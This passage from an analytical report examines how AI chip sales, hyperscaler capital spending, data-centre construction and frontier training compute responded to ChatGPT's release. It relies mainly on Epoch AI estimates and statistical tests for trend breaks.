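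Nvidia's own accounts are consistent with this. Its compute revenue rose 3.4×, from $11.3 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2023 to $38.9 billion in the next. By Epoch AI's estimates, the computing power it sold rose about 4× from 2022 to 2023, or somewhat less after allowing for a month missing from the start of the 2022 data.

This split is only arithmetic, so it does not mean that the spending would have happened without the new chip. The H100 was much faster than the A100, which may have led some buyers to spend more.

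### Price-performance since 2023

Epoch AI estimates that the price-performance of AI chips has improved by 49% a year since 2023 (90% interval 36% to 66%). It calculates price-performance by dividing the total peak performance of all the chips sold in a quarter by their total cost in constant dollars, so chips that sell in larger numbers count for more.

From the start of 2023 to mid-2024, the performance per dollar of AI chips rose by only 6% a year. It then roughly doubled each year as Blackwell chips took over from the H100. Chips bought in 2025 offered 91% more performance per dollar than those bought in 2024, which offered only 23% more than those bought in 2023.

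Epoch AI's data on spending and price-performance let us extend the split between money and hardware to all the chipmakers Epoch AI covers. The first row of the table covers only three quarters because the data begin in 2023.

| Period | Spending on chips | Computing power per dollar | Computing power sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2023 to Q4 2023 | 4.1× | 0.98× | 4.0× |
| Q4 2023 to Q4 2024 | 2.5× | 1.4× | 3.6× |
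| Q4 2024 to Q4 2025 | 1.6× | 1.8× | 2.8× |

Growth of 4.0× in three quarters is equivalent to 6.4× a year, which fits Epoch AI's rounded 6×. The 2024 row is somewhat too high because several chipmakers enter the data that year.

During 2023, all of the growth in computing power came from higher spending. H100s gave more computing power per dollar than A100s, but a shift in spending toward Nvidia and away from cheaper alternatives roughly cancelled that gain. The group that contains Google's TPUs fell from 31% of spending to 13%. TPUs appear cheaper partly because Epoch AI prices them at what Google pays its suppliers, while the price of an Nvidia chip includes Nvidia's large profit margin.

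By 2025 better hardware was contributing more to the growth in computing power than extra spending was. Spending on chips rose by about 56% that year, while computing power per dollar rose by about 80%. Computing power has grown steadily since 2024 even though growth in chip spending slowed sharply, because Blackwell chips made up for most of the slowdown. A rapid increase in spending drove the surge of 2023, but much of the later growth would have happened even with flat budgets.

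All these figures use the peak speeds on chips' specification sheets, and a different measure can give a very different growth rate. Jason Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (2026) reports that peak 8-bit computing power grew 2.6× over the year, while capacity for agentic inference (running AI models that carry out tasks in many steps) grew 4.6×. Epoch AI's index of inference performance also reflects memory and communication between chips, which peak speed does not.

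### How chip purchases multiplied within flat budgets

The five hyperscalers' capex fell from $159 billion in 2022 to $154 billion in 2023. Over almost the same period, according to Epoch AI, Nvidia's data-centre revenue, which includes networking, more than tripled from $15.0 billion to $47.5 billion. Total capex could fall while AI spending rose because AI equipment started as a small part of the total. TrendForce, a market research firm, estimated during the early rush to ChatGPT that AI servers were only about 1% of the servers in the world's data centres. Their share of spending was larger, since a server with eight H100s cost around $270,000, but there was still plenty of other spending to cut.

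The shift can be estimated roughly by assuming that the hyperscalers bought 60% of Nvidia's data-centre products in both years, close to their 63% share of the world's AI computing power in early 2024. Their purchases from Nvidia would then have risen from $9 billion to $28.5 billion, and the rest of their budgets would have fallen 16%, from $150 billion to $125.5 billion. Amazon's cut that year would account for almost half of that drop.

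The 60% is an assumption, but the calculation shows that a moderate cut in other spending was enough to make room for three times as much Nvidia equipment. Some of the money also came from buyers other than the hyperscalers. China accounted for about 19% of Nvidia's data-centre sales while Nvidia could legally export the A800 and H800, the chips it designed for that market.

Chip spending continued to outpace capex in 2024, but by then total budgets were growing too. Epoch AI estimates that worldwide spending on AI chips was about $39 billion in 2023, $120 billion in 2024 and $196 billion in 2025, in 2025 dollars. Those amounts equal 25%, 50% and 47% of the five companies' capex. In 2022, Nvidia's compute revenue equaled only about 7% of their capex. These ratios are not budget shares, because many chips went to other buyers and the count became broader in 2024. Still, they suggest that the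 hyperscalers paid for the extra chips differently in each year. In 2023 their total capex did not grow, so the money had to come from other spending. In 2024 capex rose by $87 billion, slightly more than the $81 billion increase in chip spending, so larger budgets could cover the new chips without more cuts to other spending. By 2025 chip spending was growing no faster than total capex.

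## How long did each stage take to respond?

Nvidia's sales of computing power jumped above their earlier trend in the second quarter of 2023, but the five hyperscalers' total capex did not start growing faster than its earlier rate until 2024, and the largest new data centres opened later still. The table shows how long eight responses took, measured from ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 and from GPT-4's on 14 March 2023.

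| Response | Rule for the date | Date | Months after ChatGPT | Months after GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm inside Google | Press report | 22 December 2022 | 1 | −3 |
| Microsoft's new investment in OpenAI | Announcement | 23 January 2023 | 2 | −2 |
| Nvidia's higher sales forecast | Announcement | 24 May 2023 | 6 | 2 |
| Jump in chip sales | First quarter above a path of 2.5× a year | April–June 2023 | 4–7 | 1–4 |
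| Faster capex growth | First year of growth above 28% | 2024 | 13–25 | 10–22 |
| First site of about 100,000 H100e | Estimated start of operation | 2 September 2024 | 21 | 18 |
| First training run above 10²⁶ FLOP | Release of the model | February 2025 | 27 | 23 |
| First gigawatt site | Power for the whole site, including cooling | March 2026 | 40 | 36 |

The two earliest decisions came before GPT-4's release, so the release cannot have prompted them. The decision-makers may still have known about the model, since Microsoft put a version of GPT-4 into its Bing search engine five weeks before OpenAI released it to the public.

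The last three rows record when something reached a round number, which is different from a break in trend. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, so growth of 5× a year from there would have crossed 10²⁶ FLOP in March 2024. The first known model above that level came out 11 months later. Its release date still shows how long investment took to produce a trained model, whether or not the model was above trend.

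### How much the dating rule matters

Other reasonable rules move several of these dates by months, and in the case of capex by more than a year.

| Response | Alternative rule | Date | Months after ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip sales | Whole range of estimates above the 2.5× path | July–September 2023 | 7–10 |
| Capex | Start of Epoch AI's fitted trend | April–June 2023 | 4–7 |
| Capex | Yearly total above the old 28% path | 2025 | 25–37 |
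| Large site | 80,000 H100e instead of 100,000 | August 2024 | 20 |
| Training run | Announcement of the first model larger than GPT-4 | December 2023 | 12 |
| Gigawatt site | Owner's announcement | January 2026 | 38 |
| Gigawatt site | One gigawatt for computing equipment alone | October 2026 | 47 |

For chip sales, the path starts from Nvidia's sales in the second quarter of 2022 and reaches about 178,000 H100e in the second quarter of 2023. Nvidia sold an estimated 212,000 H100e that quarter, but the low end of the estimate is 176,000, just under the path. By the third quarter, even the low end was well above the path.

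The capex response is the hardest to put a date on. The trend that Epoch AI fitted starts in the second quarter of 2023, but Epoch AI chose that quarter because GPT-4 had just come out, so the start date isn't evidence of when spending changed. Yearly growth first exceeded 28% in 2024, and the total passed the old path in 2025. 2024 is the better date for a forecaster who wants to know when companies changed course, and 2025 is better for anyone asking when they had spent more than they otherwise might have.

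### The first decisions

Google reacted within weeks. SiliconANGLE's *Report says Google is panicking over threat posed by OpenAI’s chatbot* (2022) cited a New York Times report that Google regarded chatbots like ChatGPT as a "code red" threat to its search business. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, later said he had not used the phrase himself, though according to Fortune (2023) he did not deny that someone in management had.

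Despite Google's alarm, Alphabet's spending on property and equipment rose only about 2%, from $31.5 billion in 2022 to $32.3 billion in 2023. Google could have reassigned engineers or shifted money to AI within a flat budget without changing that total.

On 23 January 2023, OpenAI (2023) announced a multi-year investment of several billion dollars from Microsoft, which had already invested in 2019 and 2021. Microsoft (2023) promised to spend more on specialised supercomputers for OpenAI's research. ChatGPT is very unlikely to have been the only reason for the deal, because the partnership was already three years old and the press had reported talks about new funding as early as October 2022. The release may have made the deal larger or quicker, but we can't tell which from the announcement alone.

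Nvidia's revenue forecast of 24 May 2023 was the first public figure that clearly departed from the past. The company expected about $11 billion in the quarter ending in July, over 50% more than the $7.2 billion of the previous quarter. It also said it had secured much more supply for the second half of the year.

A forecast like this reflects orders that customers have already placed, and the chips take months to make. Epoch AI assumes that chipmakers produce the processor dies (the pieces of silicon that do the calculations) about 16 weeks before a finished AI chip ships. That figure is for 2025, but if it also held in 2023, the dies for chips sold between April and June 2023 were made from roughly 10 December 2022 to 10 March 2023. Nearly all of them would then have existed before GPT-4's release, and Nvidia must have ordered some of them before ChatGPT's. Nvidia could also sell from stock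 or speed up production. Even so, the planned launch of the H100 probably explains part of the jump in the second quarter, and the growth later in the year is better evidence of new demand.

### Firms did not move together

Meta, by contrast, cut its capex plans for 2023. Three weeks before ChatGPT's release, it expected to spend $34–37 billion in 2023. It lowered the range to $30–33 billion that February and to $27–30 billion in July. It spent $28.1 billion, about a fifth less than the middle of the original range.

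Meta attributed its spending cut partly to a data-centre redesign for AI and partly to delays. In February 2023 it said it was moving to a cheaper design that could handle both AI and other work, which meant less construction that year. In July it cited savings on non-AI servers and late deliveries that pushed some spending into 2024. By January 2024 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was promising that the company would own 350,000 H100s by the end of the year.

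Amazon also cut its capex in 2023, mostly because of its retail business, while Microsoft raised its own. The five-company total hides these differences. So does an average capex lag of "one to two years", because one company was already building, several rearranged their budgets first, and at least one stopped to redraw its plans.

### Packaging and memory

An AI chip needs three scarce inputs. The first is the processor die, which the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes on its most advanced production lines. The second is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that feed data to the processor fast enough to keep it in use. The third is advanced packaging, which joins the two. TSMC's version, CoWoS, places the processor and memory side by side on a thin layer of silicon that holds the many short connections between them.

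Epoch AI reports that all three have been in tight supply since 2023. Packaging was the worst problem at first. In September 2023, TSMC chairman Mark Liu said TSMC could meet only about 80% of demand for CoWoS and that the shortage would last about 18 months. As his estimate implied, the packaging bottleneck started to ease in early 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026).

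Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that during the shortage in late 2023, customers waited 8 to 11 months for an H100, and that the wait had fallen to 3 or 4 months by February 2024. With a wait of 8 to 11 months, a company that decided to expand in response to GPT-4 and ordered chips in summer 2023 would have received them in spring 2024.

According to the industry figures that Epoch AI uses, TSMC's packaging capacity was about 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023, 35,000–40,000 at the end of 2024 and 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025. The midpoints of these ranges imply growth of 2.6× in 2024 and 1.9× in 2025. The computing power Nvidia sold grew at a similar rate to packaging capacity in 2024, as one would expect if packaging were the limit. It grew faster than packaging capacity in 2025 because each of the newer Blackwell chips has far more computing power than earlier chips.

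Epoch AI estimated how much of the world's supply of advanced processor dies, packaging and memory went to the four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon), to find out which of these parts limited production in 2025. It took its estimates of chip sales, added chips and parts in Nvidia's and AMD's inventories, and used each chip's specifications to calculate the silicon, packaging and memory required. It also shifted the supply figures back in time, because packaging happens about 8 weeks before shipment and die production about 16. The four companies used over 90% of the packaging and of the memory (by value), but only about 12% of the advanced processor dies. Epoch AI concludes that packaging and memory were the main bottlenecks.

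The reasoning is that a company that needs more dies can outbid phone and laptop makers, which use most of them, but there are no other buyers left to outbid for packaging and memory, so extra supply of those has to come from new production lines.

One weakness in this argument is that AI companies would take nearly all of the CoWoS and HBM supply even in a glut, because both have few uses outside AI. The share shows that more money could not have diverted much supply from other industries, but it doesn't show that anyone was short. Better evidence for a shortage is that all three makers of HBM had practically sold out by 2026, and that large customers had reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at one of them, SK Hynix. Epoch AI's figures for packaging also differ somewhat. In its later summary, the four companies' share is roughly 80–85% once TSMC had expanded in 2025.

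Memory became the tightest constraint during 2025 as TSMC relieved the previous bottleneck, and Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to last through 2027. The four companies' spending on chip components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and memory accounted for about $20 billion of the $30 billion increase.

### Power and construction

Chips also need a building with enough electricity. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre, which uses roughly as much power as a million American homes, takes about 2.1 years to build. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (November 2025) gave a range of 1 to 3.6 years for the sites it followed, including projections for unfinished ones.

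These durations depend on Epoch AI's conventions. Epoch AI measures from the first land clearing or construction visible in satellite images or recorded in local permits. It assumes that a building begins operating 150 days after its roof is finished, unless the cooling or power equipment is still missing. It counts a site as reaching one gigawatt when the power for the whole facility, including cooling, reaches that level. This threshold is easier to reach than one gigawatt of IT power, which is the power for the computing equipment alone. To convert IT power to facility power, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* multiplies by about 1.2 for companies such as Amazon and Google and by about 1.4 for most others.

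Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Anthropic uses, was probably the first to reach a gigawatt. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* estimates 910 MW of IT power in March 2026, or about 1,090 MW for the whole facility. IT power alone passed a gigawatt in October. Epoch AI's site records let us split the lags for this site and two others into steps.

| Site and milestone | ChatGPT to start of work (months) | Start of work to first operation (months) | First operation to milestone (months) | Total (months) |
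|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1, 100,000 H100e | 16.8 | 3.6 | 0.7 | 21.1 |
| New Carlisle, 1 GW | 14.3 | 16.4 | 9.0 | 39.7 |
| Colossus 2, 1 GW | 27.0 | 7.7 | 7.9 | 42.5 |

The decimals help the steps add up, apart from rounding, but they overstate how precise the estimates are. Epoch AI expects its operating dates for record-holding sites to be within three months of the actual dates about 80% of the time.

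More than a year passed after ChatGPT's release before work began at any of the three sites. Companies first had to choose land, negotiate for power and order equipment, none of which is visible from a satellite. At New Carlisle, this earlier stage took about as long as constructing the first buildings.

The construction time depends heavily on the starting point. DataCenterNews' *AWS’s $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic’s AI growth* (2025) says that construction at New Carlisle began in September 2024 and that seven buildings were running within seven months. Epoch AI starts from the first land clearing in February 2024 and has the same seven buildings operating in June 2025, more than 16 months later. Anyone who quotes a record construction time should say whether it includes preparing the ground.

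Construction also ran late, even against recent forecasts. In November 2025 Epoch AI expected five sites to pass one gigawatt of facility power by July 2026. New Carlisle reached that level about two months after its forecast date. Colossus 2, the Memphis site of Elon Musk's AI company xAI (now part of SpaceX and called SpaceXAI), was due in February and reached it between April and mid-June. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, missed its July date by several months. Epoch AI's latest figures for IT power are 676 MW at Meta's Prometheus and 636 MW at Microsoft's site near Atlanta, so both are below one gigawatt of facility power even with the larger conversion factor.

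Companies tend to announce milestones before they reach them. In January 2026 Musk announced that Colossus 2 had reached a gigawatt. According to 3DTested, Epoch AI found that the site then had only about 350 MW of cooling, too little to run the advertised number of chips at full power even in winter.

### What made Colossus 1 fast

The first site with about 100,000 H100e was xAI's Colossus 1, also in Memphis. OODA Loop's *xAI's Colossus 2* quotes the research firm SemiAnalysis as saying that xAI built it "from scratch in 122 days". Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* supports the speed but not the claim that xAI built it from scratch. Work started on 24 April 2024 in a former Electrolux appliance factory, and about 100,000 chips were running by 2 September, 131 days later.

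xAI skipped the longest part of a normal project by using an existing building. It could begin with cooling, wiring and servers, while Amazon spent more than a year at New Carlisle clearing land and putting up structures before any chip could run.

xAI also started with an amount of power that the city could nearly provide. Memphis's utility expected the site to use up to 150 MW, Fortune (2024) reported, which is about a seventh of a gigawatt. The limit appeared when xAI wanted more. In January 2025 the utility warned that it might not have enough electricity for the expansion, as Mathews (2025) reported in Fortune. xAI added gas turbines to get around the grid, and it did so again for Colossus 2. There, Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* notes, it put the turbines just across the state line in Mississippi, possibly because it could get approval faster.

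Colossus 1 also benefited from its timing. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia had sold about 95,000 H100s worldwide by the end of March 2023, fewer than the 100,000 in Colossus 1, so the Memphis site could not have been built in early 2023 no matter how fast construction went. In the second quarter of 2024, Nvidia sold about 650,000, and 100,000 chips were only 15% of that quarter's sales.

Musk founded xAI in 2023, after ChatGPT's release. The company had no existing cloud business to support, so it could put everything into one large training site. But the 131 days are a small part of the 21-month lag, since almost 17 months passed before work started. A fast builder can cut construction from years to months if it finds a suitable building and enough power, but it still has to wait for chips to exist and for someone to decide to buy them.

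### From finished site to released model

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) identifies xAI's Grok 3 as the first model in its data to exceed 10²⁶ FLOP. Grok 3 was released in February 2025, five and a half months after Colossus 1 reached 100,000 chips. The final training run may have taken less than half of that time, since 100,000 H100s at a quarter of their peak 8-bit speed perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about 23 days. A larger run takes proportionally longer, and developers also need time for experiments, post-training and tests.

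By the same arithmetic, the chips for such a run existed much earlier. Twenty thousand H100s would have needed about 117 days, and Nvidia had sold about 246,000 by the middle of 2023. No known developer used enough of them for a run of this size and released the result in 2024. The chips went to many buyers, who also wanted them for other work.

Release dates can also mislead in the opposite direction, making a model look like a response to ChatGPT when its developer had already trained it. GPT-4 came out three and a half months after ChatGPT and used far more computation than any earlier OpenAI model. But OpenAI had finished training it in August 2022, before ChatGPT came out, so ChatGPT's success can't have affected its size. OpenAI then took about seven months to test and release it.

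Google's Gemini Ultra is a less clear case. Google announced it in December 2023, a year after ChatGPT's release, and opened it to the public in February 2024. Epoch AI estimates that it took more computation than GPT-4. Google said in May 2023 that Gemini was still in training, so the plan may well predate ChatGPT. Google also trained the model largely on TPU v4 chips, a generation it was using before November 2022. If ChatGPT did lead Google to make the run larger or start it sooner, it did so by giving more of its existing chips to one project. That is the quickest way to respond, and it requires no new buildings, but it only works until a company runs out of chips to reassign.

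If we count only models trained on hardware that the developer bought after ChatGPT's release, Gemini Ultra is excluded and Grok 3 is the clearest early case. It came out 27 months after ChatGPT. Sequoia Capital's estimates of building and training times imply that a company that decided to build immediately after ChatGPT's release would have had a model between late 2024 and late 2025, and Grok 3 arrived near the start of that window. xAI started much later than such a company would have, but made up the time by building faster.

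### The largest single data centre

The record for computing capacity at one site rose from 100,000 H100e at Colossus 1 in September 2024 to 200,000 in February 2025, when xAI doubled that site, and to 300,000 at New Carlisle that June. Colossus 2 passed a million in June 2026, and Epoch AI now estimates its capacity at about 1.5 million.

Epoch AI fitted a trend to the records from August 2024 to May 2026 and found growth of 3.3× a year, or a doubling every seven months. The rate is uncertain because the fit uses only ten data points. When Epoch AI randomly varied the dates and capacities within their likely errors, 90% of the fitted growth rates fell between 2.3× and 5.1× a year.

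The largest sites have become enormous, but the evidence that the investment wave changed their growth rate is weak. The best earlier comparison is *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, which found that the ten leading systems grew 2.5× a year in performance between 2019 and early 2025, and that systems owned by companies grew 2.7×. Both rates lie within the newer study's range. The two studies also measure slightly different things, since the older one used 16-bit speed and counted the top ten systems, while the newer one uses 8-bit speed and counts only the record holder.

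Power has grown more slowly than computing capacity. In September 2026 Epoch AI reported that the record for IT power had doubled every ten months since mid-2024, or grown 2.3× a year. More efficient chips account for the rest of the yearly growth in capacity, a factor of about 1.4. A builder that can only double its electricity supply can therefore install about three times as much computing capacity if it buys newer chips.

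The record for the largest site is unlikely to rise smoothly from here. In June 2026, Epoch AI expected no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, and then several very large ones to open within months of each other. One of these is Meta's Hyperion in Louisiana, expected to have about 3.7 million H100e in January 2028. Work there was already visible in December 2024, so even a company as rich as Meta would have needed about three years to get the site's first large block of chips running.

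## Did the largest training runs grow faster than before?

The largest known training runs grew about as fast after ChatGPT's release as before it. Between GPT-4 in March 2023 and xAI's Grok 4 in July 2025, the record for training compute rose about 25-fold. That is 4× a year, at the low end of the 4–5× that Epoch AI had measured for earlier years. Chip sales jumped in 2023 and capex in 2026 is far above its earlier trend, but training compute shows no matching break up to mid-2025. Compute figures for later models are only rough guesses.

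### The trend before ChatGPT

The baseline comes from a May 2024 study by Epoch AI. It used 333 estimates of training compute for notable models from 2010 onwards, about three times as many as Epoch AI had in 2022. A model counts as notable if it has a highly cited paper, a record score on a recognised benchmark, historical importance or many users.

Training compute for these models grew 4.1× a year, with a 90% interval of 3.7× to 4.6×. For models that were among the ten largest when they came out, it grew faster on average, at 5.3× a year, but growth slowed around 2018 to 4.2× a year (3.6× to 4.9×).

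Epoch AI tentatively attributes the slowdown to hardware limits. Early experiments were small compared with the computing power researchers already had, so once researchers saw that larger models worked better, they could scale up quickly on existing machines. Beyond about 10²² FLOP, they needed large dedicated clusters and better chips, which took longer to get.

The 4.2× figure leaves out two of DeepMind's game-playing systems, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, which used most of their training compute to simulate games. Including them raises the frontier just before 2018 and lowers estimated growth afterwards to 3.3× a year, so the baseline depends substantially on whether these two unusual models are counted.

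Training compute for language models grew 9.5× a year between June 2017 and May 2024, but much of that growth came from starting small and catching up with the largest models in other fields. For the ten largest language models, growth slowed to 5.0× a year (3.1× to 7.3×) around June 2020, close to the release of GPT-3. Almost any later growth would look like a slowdown next to 9.5×, so 4–5× a year is the better comparison for the years after ChatGPT.

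A forecaster in mid-2020 would have been much less sure. In the data up to GPT-3's release, training compute grew 3.2× a year for all notable models and 6.9× a year for the ten largest. Extrapolating at those rates from GPT-3's 3 × 10²³ FLOP gives between 8 × 10²⁴ and 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP for a record model in March 2023. GPT-4 used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is well inside that range, but a model trained with three times as much compute would have been inside it too.

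### How Epoch AI tested for a break

Epoch AI first fitted a straight line to the logarithm of training compute against release date, which assumes exponential growth. It then fitted three alternatives: a "kink", where the slope can change at some date; a "jump", where the level can also change at that date; and hyperbolic growth, where the growth rate keeps rising. The changes in slope and level correspond to β₃ and β₂ in the regression formula for an interrupted time series, except that Epoch AI estimated the date from the data instead of fixing it at ChatGPT's release.

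A more flexible curve always fits at least as well, so the comparison needs a penalty for flexibility. Epoch AI mainly used the Bayesian Information Criterion (BIC):

BIC = *k* ln *n* − 2 ln *L*

Here *n* is the number of models, *k* is the number of values the fit can adjust, and *L* is the probability of the observed data under the best fit. A lower BIC is better. With 333 models, each extra adjustable value adds ln 333 = 5.8 points, so a kink or jump lowers the BIC only if the improvement in fit subtracts more points than its extra values add. A difference of *d* points corresponds to odds of very roughly e^(*d*/2) to 1 in favor of the fit with the lower BIC.

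Epoch AI also used cross-validation, fitting the curve to nine-tenths of the models, predicting the remaining tenth, and repeating this until it had predicted every model. To see how much the results depended on particular models, it used the bootstrap, repeating the whole fit 1,000 times for each series. Each repetition used a new random sample of the same size, drawn from the original models so that some appeared more than once and others not at all.

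The table shows the best kink and the best jump for each series, with the AlphaGo systems left out of the top ten. A positive change in BIC means the plain exponential did better.

| Series | Growth per year with no break | Best kink | Change in BIC | Best jump | Change in BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notable models | 4.1× | December 2018 | +6 | December 2018 | +9 |
| Ten largest models | 5.3× | January 2018 | −21 | August 2018 | −19 |
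| Notable language models | 9.5× | September 2019 | +10 | November 2022 | +12 |
| Ten largest language models | 10.0× | June 2020 | −15 | June 2020 | −16 |

### A jump in November 2022?

For notable language models, a jump in the training compute trend fits the data best at November 2022, the month of ChatGPT's release, but the timing is almost certainly a coincidence.

The plain exponential scores 12 BIC points better than a trend with a jump, which corresponds to odds of roughly 400 to 1 in its favor. The jump did better in only 35% of the bootstrap samples, and the 90% interval for its date runs from January 2018 to November 2023. The late end of that interval may come from Epoch AI's rule that each side of a break must contain at least ten AI models. A line fitted to the short, scattered run of AI models after the supposed jump gives growth of 71× a year, with an interval from 3.9× to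 almost 10,000×.

The timing also doesn't fit an effect of ChatGPT. Even GPT-4 had already been trained when ChatGPT was released in November 2022, and any effect on training compute should show up in models released at least a year after that.

The two series for the largest models show a clear break, a slowdown in growth that came years before ChatGPT. For the ten largest language models, the interval for the date of the jump ends in February 2022.

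Epoch AI's curves are limited evidence against a later acceleration because each allows only one break, placed where it most improves the fit. The large slowdown in 2018 or 2020 takes that break, so a smaller acceleration in 2023 might not show up in the results. A better test would start after mid-2020, fix the break date in advance and allow for a lag.

Epoch AI looked separately at Google, whose Gemini Ultra was the most plausible case of a company suddenly scaling up after ChatGPT. A curve with a jump scored 34 points better on the BIC than a plain exponential, but the best-fitting date for the jump was January 2018, nearly five years before ChatGPT. The curve with a jump was also slightly worse at predicting models left out of the fit. Whether Google's growth appeared to speed up or slow down depended on details of the fit. Epoch AI kept the plain exponential of 4.9× a year and judged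 Gemini Ultra consistent with it.

### Why the early data could not settle it

The study also measured growth from February 2022, when Epoch AI had last updated its analysis, to May 2024. Training compute for notable models grew 4.4× a year, almost the same rate as before. But the 90% interval runs from 1.5× to 11.8×, so growth could have slowed sharply or risen to almost three times the old rate.

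The interval is so wide because notable models differ enormously in size, from small but influential university models to GPT-4. The mean squared error in cross-validation was 3.3, apparently in squared powers of ten. Its square root is 1.8 powers of ten, so a typical model's compute differed from the line's prediction by a factor of about 60. With that much scatter, a moderate change in slope would not show up over 27 months.

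If growth had doubled from about 4× to 8× a year in February 2022, the largest training runs would have been almost five times as large by May 2024 as on the old path. On a natural log scale, the published interval implies a standard error of about 0.63, and the difference between 4.1× and 8× is 0.67. A test at the 10% level would therefore have detected the acceleration only about 28% of the time. The estimate of 4.4× is precise enough to show that growth did not rise tenfold or collapse, but not to distinguish the old trend from a doubling of the growth factor.

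The uncertainty shrinks quickly as the period lengthens, because a longer period adds models and spreads them over more time. If notable models kept arriving at the same rate and with the same scatter, about four years of data would give an 80% chance of detecting an increase from 4× to 8×. Four years from February 2022 is early 2026, so enough time has passed for a useful test, but fewer of the important models now have reliable compute estimates.

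Later summaries still give the old rate. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported that training compute for language models among the five largest at release had grown 5× a year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in total. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) also treats constant compute growth between 2019 and 2025 as an empirical fact.

Frontier training compute grew 5.0× a year up to May 2024 and 5× a year over the whole period, which suggests that growth did not accelerate much after May 2024. If it had risen to 8× a year from then until mid-2026, the average since mid-2020 would be about 5.9×. That is just inside Epoch AI's interval of 4× to 6×, so the average does not rule out such an acceleration.

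The series may also end earlier than its publication date suggests. At 5× a year, compute takes 5.7 years to grow 10,000-fold, which counting from January 2020 leads only to autumn 2025. This is weak evidence because 10,000 is a round number, but it fits with the lack of newer record models in Epoch AI's data. In a summary that links to polling data from July 2026, a year after Grok 4's release, Epoch AI still names it as the largest known training run.

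### From GPT-4 to Grok 4

The record models can be compared directly with the old path. Starting from GPT-4's 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP on 14 March 2023, the path after *t* years is:

*C* = 2 × 10²⁵ × *g*^*t*

where *g* is 4 or 5. Grok 4 came out 2.32 years after GPT-4. At 4× a year, compute would have grown 25-fold by then and reached 5.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At 5× a year it would have grown 42-fold and reached 8.4 × 10²⁶. Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 is about 5 × 10²⁶, almost exactly on the 4× path.

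The next table does the same for other models, using estimates from Epoch AI's list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP where available. Amounts are in units of 10²⁵ FLOP. The last row is a calculation for a hypothetical training run.

| Model | Release | Estimated compute | 4× path | 5× path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Gemini Ultra | December 2023 | 5 | 5.5 | 6.5 |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 46 | 29 | 45 |
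| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 6.4 | 30 | 47 |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 15 | 42 | 68 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 50 | 50 | 84 |
| Run on 200,000 H100s | mid-2026 | 130 | 190 | 400 |

Grok 3 was on the 5× path in February 2025, but the record hardly moved over the next five months, so Grok 4 was on the 4× path. Because records rise in steps, the measured growth rate is higher just after a step than just before the next one.

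GPT-4 used about twice as much training compute as it would have if growth from GPT-3 had been 4× a year, which makes later growth look slower. From GPT-3 to Grok 4, training compute grew 4.3× a year over five years, which also shows no sign of an acceleration.

A growth rate calculated from two models depends on the accuracy of both compute estimates. Epoch AI estimated GPT-4's compute from the hardware and the length of the training run, and it grades the result as low-precision. If the estimates for GPT-4 and Grok 4 were each wrong by a factor of two in opposite directions, the true rate could be as low as 2.2× or as high as 7.3× a year. Grok 4's position on the path therefore doesn't prove that growth stayed at exactly 4×.

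The estimate for Grok 3 is at least consistent with xAI's hardware. Running at a quarter of their peak speed, the first 100,000 H100s at Colossus 1 would have needed about 106 of the 168 days before the model's release, leaving two months for other work. Some commentators have suggested that xAI completed a run of 10²⁷ FLOP. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calls that claim dubious and notes that other estimates are closer to 10²⁶.

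Chip sales ended 2023 at about 2.4 times their steady-growth level. If the largest training runs had exceeded their trend by the same factor, the record in July 2025 would have been 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP on the 4× path and 2 × 10²⁷ on the 5× path. The known record was less than half the smaller figure. Errors in the estimates could explain that gap, but nothing in the data suggests that the errors are in that direction.

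### The largest runs of 2026

No good estimate exists for the largest models of 2026, so the best one can do is start from the hardware. Suppose a developer trained a model on 200,000 H100s, or other chips with the same total speed, for three months, and reached 40% of their peak 8-bit speed:

200,000 × 2 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.9 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP

Outside guesses for Mythos, Anthropic's largest Claude model of 2026, are also around 1.0–1.3 × 10²⁷. They rest on similar reasoning about how many chips the company could have used, so they are not independent confirmation.

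A model of this size would be close to the 4× path if it were released in April 2026. If it were released in the middle of the year, it would be about a third below that path, and growth since GPT-4 would have been 3.5× a year. The estimate also depends on the numerical precision assumed. An H100 performs 16-bit arithmetic at half the speed of 8-bit, so training in 16-bit would halve the estimate to about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, barely more than Grok 4 used.

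Some experts expected even slower growth. After GPT-5's release in the summer of 2025, Josh You of Epoch AI told the publication Transformer that he did not expect a pretraining run of 10²⁷ FLOP until 2027. Pretraining is the first and traditionally largest part of training, in which a language model learns from a very large body of text. If the first such run appeared at the start of 2027, the record for pretraining compute would have grown 2.8× a year since GPT-4. Total training compute could have grown faster, because developers have been adding more post-training.

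By early December 2026, the 4× path reaches about 3.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP and the 5× path reaches 8 × 10²⁷. Under the same assumptions as above, a three-month run of 3.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP would need roughly 550,000 H100e. Colossus 2 passed a million H100e in June, so at least one site had enough chips to keep the record on the 4× path. However, no released model has a public compute estimate that large. The record for 2026 might therefore be on trend or well below it, and there is no evidence that it is above.

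### Most leading models stayed close to GPT-4

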